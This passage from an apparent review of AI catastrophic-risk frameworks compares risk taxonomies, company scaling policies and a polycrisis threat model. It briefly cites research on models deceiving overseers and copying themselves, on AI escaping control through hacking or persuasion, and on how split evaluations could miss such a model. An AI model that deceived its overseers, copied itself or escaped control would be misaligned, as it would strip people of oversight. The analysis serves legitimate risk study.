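| Survivors never recover | No direct evidence | Stored seeds, tools and knowledge |

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish mechanisms that people have observed, plausible extrapolations from them, and existential outcomes. The evidence gets weaker from the first category to the last, so a reader who is convinced by the observed mechanisms has still learned very little about existential outcomes.

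Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, so one proposal is to measure narrower things. Researchers could estimate how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time, how often intervention then succeeds, and how often essential services recover from a disruption. Detection is in time only if an effective response is still possible, so even an accurate alarm would not count if it came after missiles had been launched.

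They also warn that adding barriers helps less if the barriers share a weakness, as the ten water plants with the same control software did. Suppose two officers each believe one false alarm in ten. If they judge independently, both will believe about one in 100, but if they rely on the same AI summary, both could believe nearly one in ten.

The chance of avoiding extinction or another permanent loss after a catastrophe can fall even when the world is getting safer. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 possible futures include a catastrophe, and five of those end in permanent loss. The chance of avoiding permanent loss after a catastrophe is then 95%. A new safeguard prevents 60 of the catastrophes, only one of which would have led to permanent loss. Four of the remaining 40 still do, so the chance falls to 90%, although there are fewer catastrophes and fewer permanent losses.

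The method guards well against stories that move too quickly from a clever machine to the end of the world. It is less suited to dangers that people can't describe, such as the unpredictable moves that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from a superintelligence. An analyst can treat an unexplained step as unknown rather than impossible, but a government can't use an unknown step to choose between safeguards.

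### Different causes, the same famine

Analysts can also start from the damage and work backwards. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), sorts risks by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people don't prevent or limit it. In an asteroid impact, for example, the critical system might be food production, dust in the atmosphere would spread the damage, and prevention would fail because nobody could deflect the asteroid.

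The classification covers eight scenarios, including pandemics, nuclear war and a volcanic super-eruption. It shows that asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. A way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them. An engineer trying to improve the AI adviser would probably not think of this, but if a nuclear war happened anyway, it could save more lives than a better adviser.

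Avin and colleagues also look at how institutions fail. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also meant to promote it. A defence ministry could make a similar mistake if only the office that wanted an AI adviser had to approve it.

The approach has two drawbacks for describing AI. Weaponised AI is one of the eight scenarios, although AI could also contribute to several of the others. The classification is also designed for disasters that threaten people's ability to survive in their present form. If people stayed healthy and well fed but permanently lost their say over the future, it might appear that no critical system had failed.

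### How official and company categories draw the lines

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks, which Chin lists as CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code also covers the nature of a risk, including how fast it develops, whether it is hard to reverse and whether it could compound or cascade. It combines its list of risks with risk modelling, which it defines as a way of specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise.

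The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks by how the harm comes about. Its categories are misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread use of AI. It says these categories can overlap and do not cover every risk.

The leading companies rely more on capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026), but said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for what models can do and, in one case, for how people use them.

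| Framework | Main categories |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Misuse, malfunctions, systemic risks |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research in key fields |

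Google DeepMind also uses "critical capability levels". It says that in its assessments it searches systematically for risks and decides explicitly whether they are acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

These company policies are voluntary, but they have influenced the law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks were a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. They also affect what companies disclose. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

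A capability threshold is useful only to the extent that tests can show whether a model has passed it. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify these tests in detail, so it asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument about misaligned AI by defending eight claims and assessing specific pathways separately. One claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which must be especially hard to establish because it depends partly on pathways nobody has considered.

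*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes basing thresholds for biological and cyber misuse on expected harm. Analysts would estimate the harm without AI in several scenarios, then the additional harm with it, using test scores as evidence. Suppose a model raised the annual chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%. It would add 20 expected deaths a year. If restricting access to vetted scientists removed nine-tenths of that increase, the model would add two. Whether a model is acceptable could therefore depend on how it is released. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly rates biological AI by its capabilities, who can access it, and how serious the consequences could be.

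The nuclear crisis doesn't fit well into most of these categories. Nobody used the AI to make a weapon, and the leader was free to ignore its advice. It could count as a malfunction under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, or as a systemic risk if many governments relied on the same adviser. Anthropic says its category for misaligned AI may eventually apply to systems used within government, but an adviser that was simply wrong would not obviously qualify. OpenAI's three areas don't clearly cover the case either. Governments that buy such systems would need their own tests, because the developer's framework may not cover this kind of failure.

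### An AI that crosses the categories

Separate categories are practical because testing a model's knowledge of viruses requires different experts from testing whether it can break into a network, and because a company needs to know which safeguards to improve. But a superintelligence could use several abilities in one plan. Generous and colleagues cite research in which models deceived their overseers, persuaded people more effectively than humans did, and showed some potential to copy themselves. They warn that a model which combined such abilities could become a new kind of threat actor, and that dealing with threats one at a time may give a false sense of security.

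Separate tests could miss such a combination. A company might test a model's knowledge of biology without network access, test its hacking without a biological task, and look for disobedience in a setting that offers few opportunities for biological work or hacking. The model could pass all three without anyone knowing how it would behave with every tool at once. Sienicki and Sienicki list this among the ways evaluation can fail.

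Safeguards can have the same problem, because filters on customers' requests don't restrain the AI itself. Chin's pathways also show the overlap, because biological weapons appear in both the CBRN example and the example of sudden loss of control.

The companies' frameworks do connect some threats. Anthropic monitors automated AI research partly because rapid progress there could speed up many other threats. A forum post about the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This makes sense if the main fear is an AI that escapes control by hacking, but less sense for an AI that is poor at hacking and very good at persuading people to give it access.

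Companies could keep their specialist tests and add others that follow a whole pathway in a safe simulation. Safeguards at steps that several pathways share, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would also help.

### Harm that builds up

Most of these methods are designed to find a chain of events that leads to one great disaster. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes such "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions spread through connected systems and push them past critical thresholds. Chin compares this to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from American share prices, which recovered within half an hour. The crash was sudden, but the market's dependence on automated trading had grown over years.

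*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) sets out a version of this idea in three claims. The first is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and greater inequality. The second is that these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately. The third is that the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is inevitable.

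The scenario begins with power spread among many people and institutions, rather than with a superintelligence that wants to conquer the world. Bales also assumes that change is slow enough for people to follow and that no AI pursues a goal without limit. The argument is therefore relevant even to readers who find a sudden takeover far-fetched.

The second claim is the most important. Bales explains that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Suppose a country's emergency services can handle 100 serious incidents a day, and a wave of cyberattacks and an outbreak of disease each cause 80 a day. The services can handle every incident if the two disasters happen in different months, but if they happen together, 60 of the 160 daily incidents go unanswered. Assessing each disaster separately and adding the results would predict no unanswered incidents.

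Bales describes four ways this could happen more widely. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated crises could exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 sometimes left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and so have less reason to fix it. Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what was wrong.

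Such a weakened society could reach a permanent catastrophe by three routes, all of which Bales calls speculative. A few people, companies or states might gain extreme power and keep it. Competition might push institutions to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow goals, until people could no longer take back control. An AI takeover would also become easier, because the AI might already hold a lot of power and people would be less able to organise resistance.

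Bales deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong and mostly sets aside the ways AI could improve cyber defence or help governments work better. Harms can also offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents worse ones. The paper therefore makes a good case that analysts should assess harms together, but a much weaker case that the total would be catastrophic.

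### Can anyone test it?

One objection to a theory of accumulating harm is that almost any bad news could seem to confirm it. No single event would show that the catastrophe had begun, and a supporter could always say that society had not yet reached the threshold. Companies also have a practical reason to avoid assessing threats like this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as a relevant risk only if it meets five criteria, including that the danger is measurable.

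That rule makes sense for deciding whether to release a model, since a company needs a result it can act on, but it doesn't justify everyone ignoring the danger. Harm that builds up across thousands of products and institutions might never show up in a test of one model, and no single company could measure it. Saeri and colleagues at least include the loss of human agency among their 24 risks, so experts can compare it with the others.

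Bales compares assessing such a threat to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers investigate plausible failures without proving that any of them will happen. However, those engineers can test many of a spacecraft's parts before launch, while nobody can test how the sudden-takeover scenario or the polycrisis would end.

Researchers can still test the claim about interaction using records of past cyberattacks, epidemics and blackouts. If Bales is right, a disaster should usually do more damage when it strikes a society already dealing with another. If overlapping disasters did no more damage than separate ones, the theory would lose much of its support. Finding that they did more would not show whether a society could ever become too weak to recover.

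Governments could also measure how dependent they are becoming on AI. An agency could switch off its AI systems for a day, under safe conditions, and record how long its staff took to restore essential services. If that time grew every year, the agency would have a reason to retrain staff and keep alternatives available before it knew whether a catastrophe was coming.
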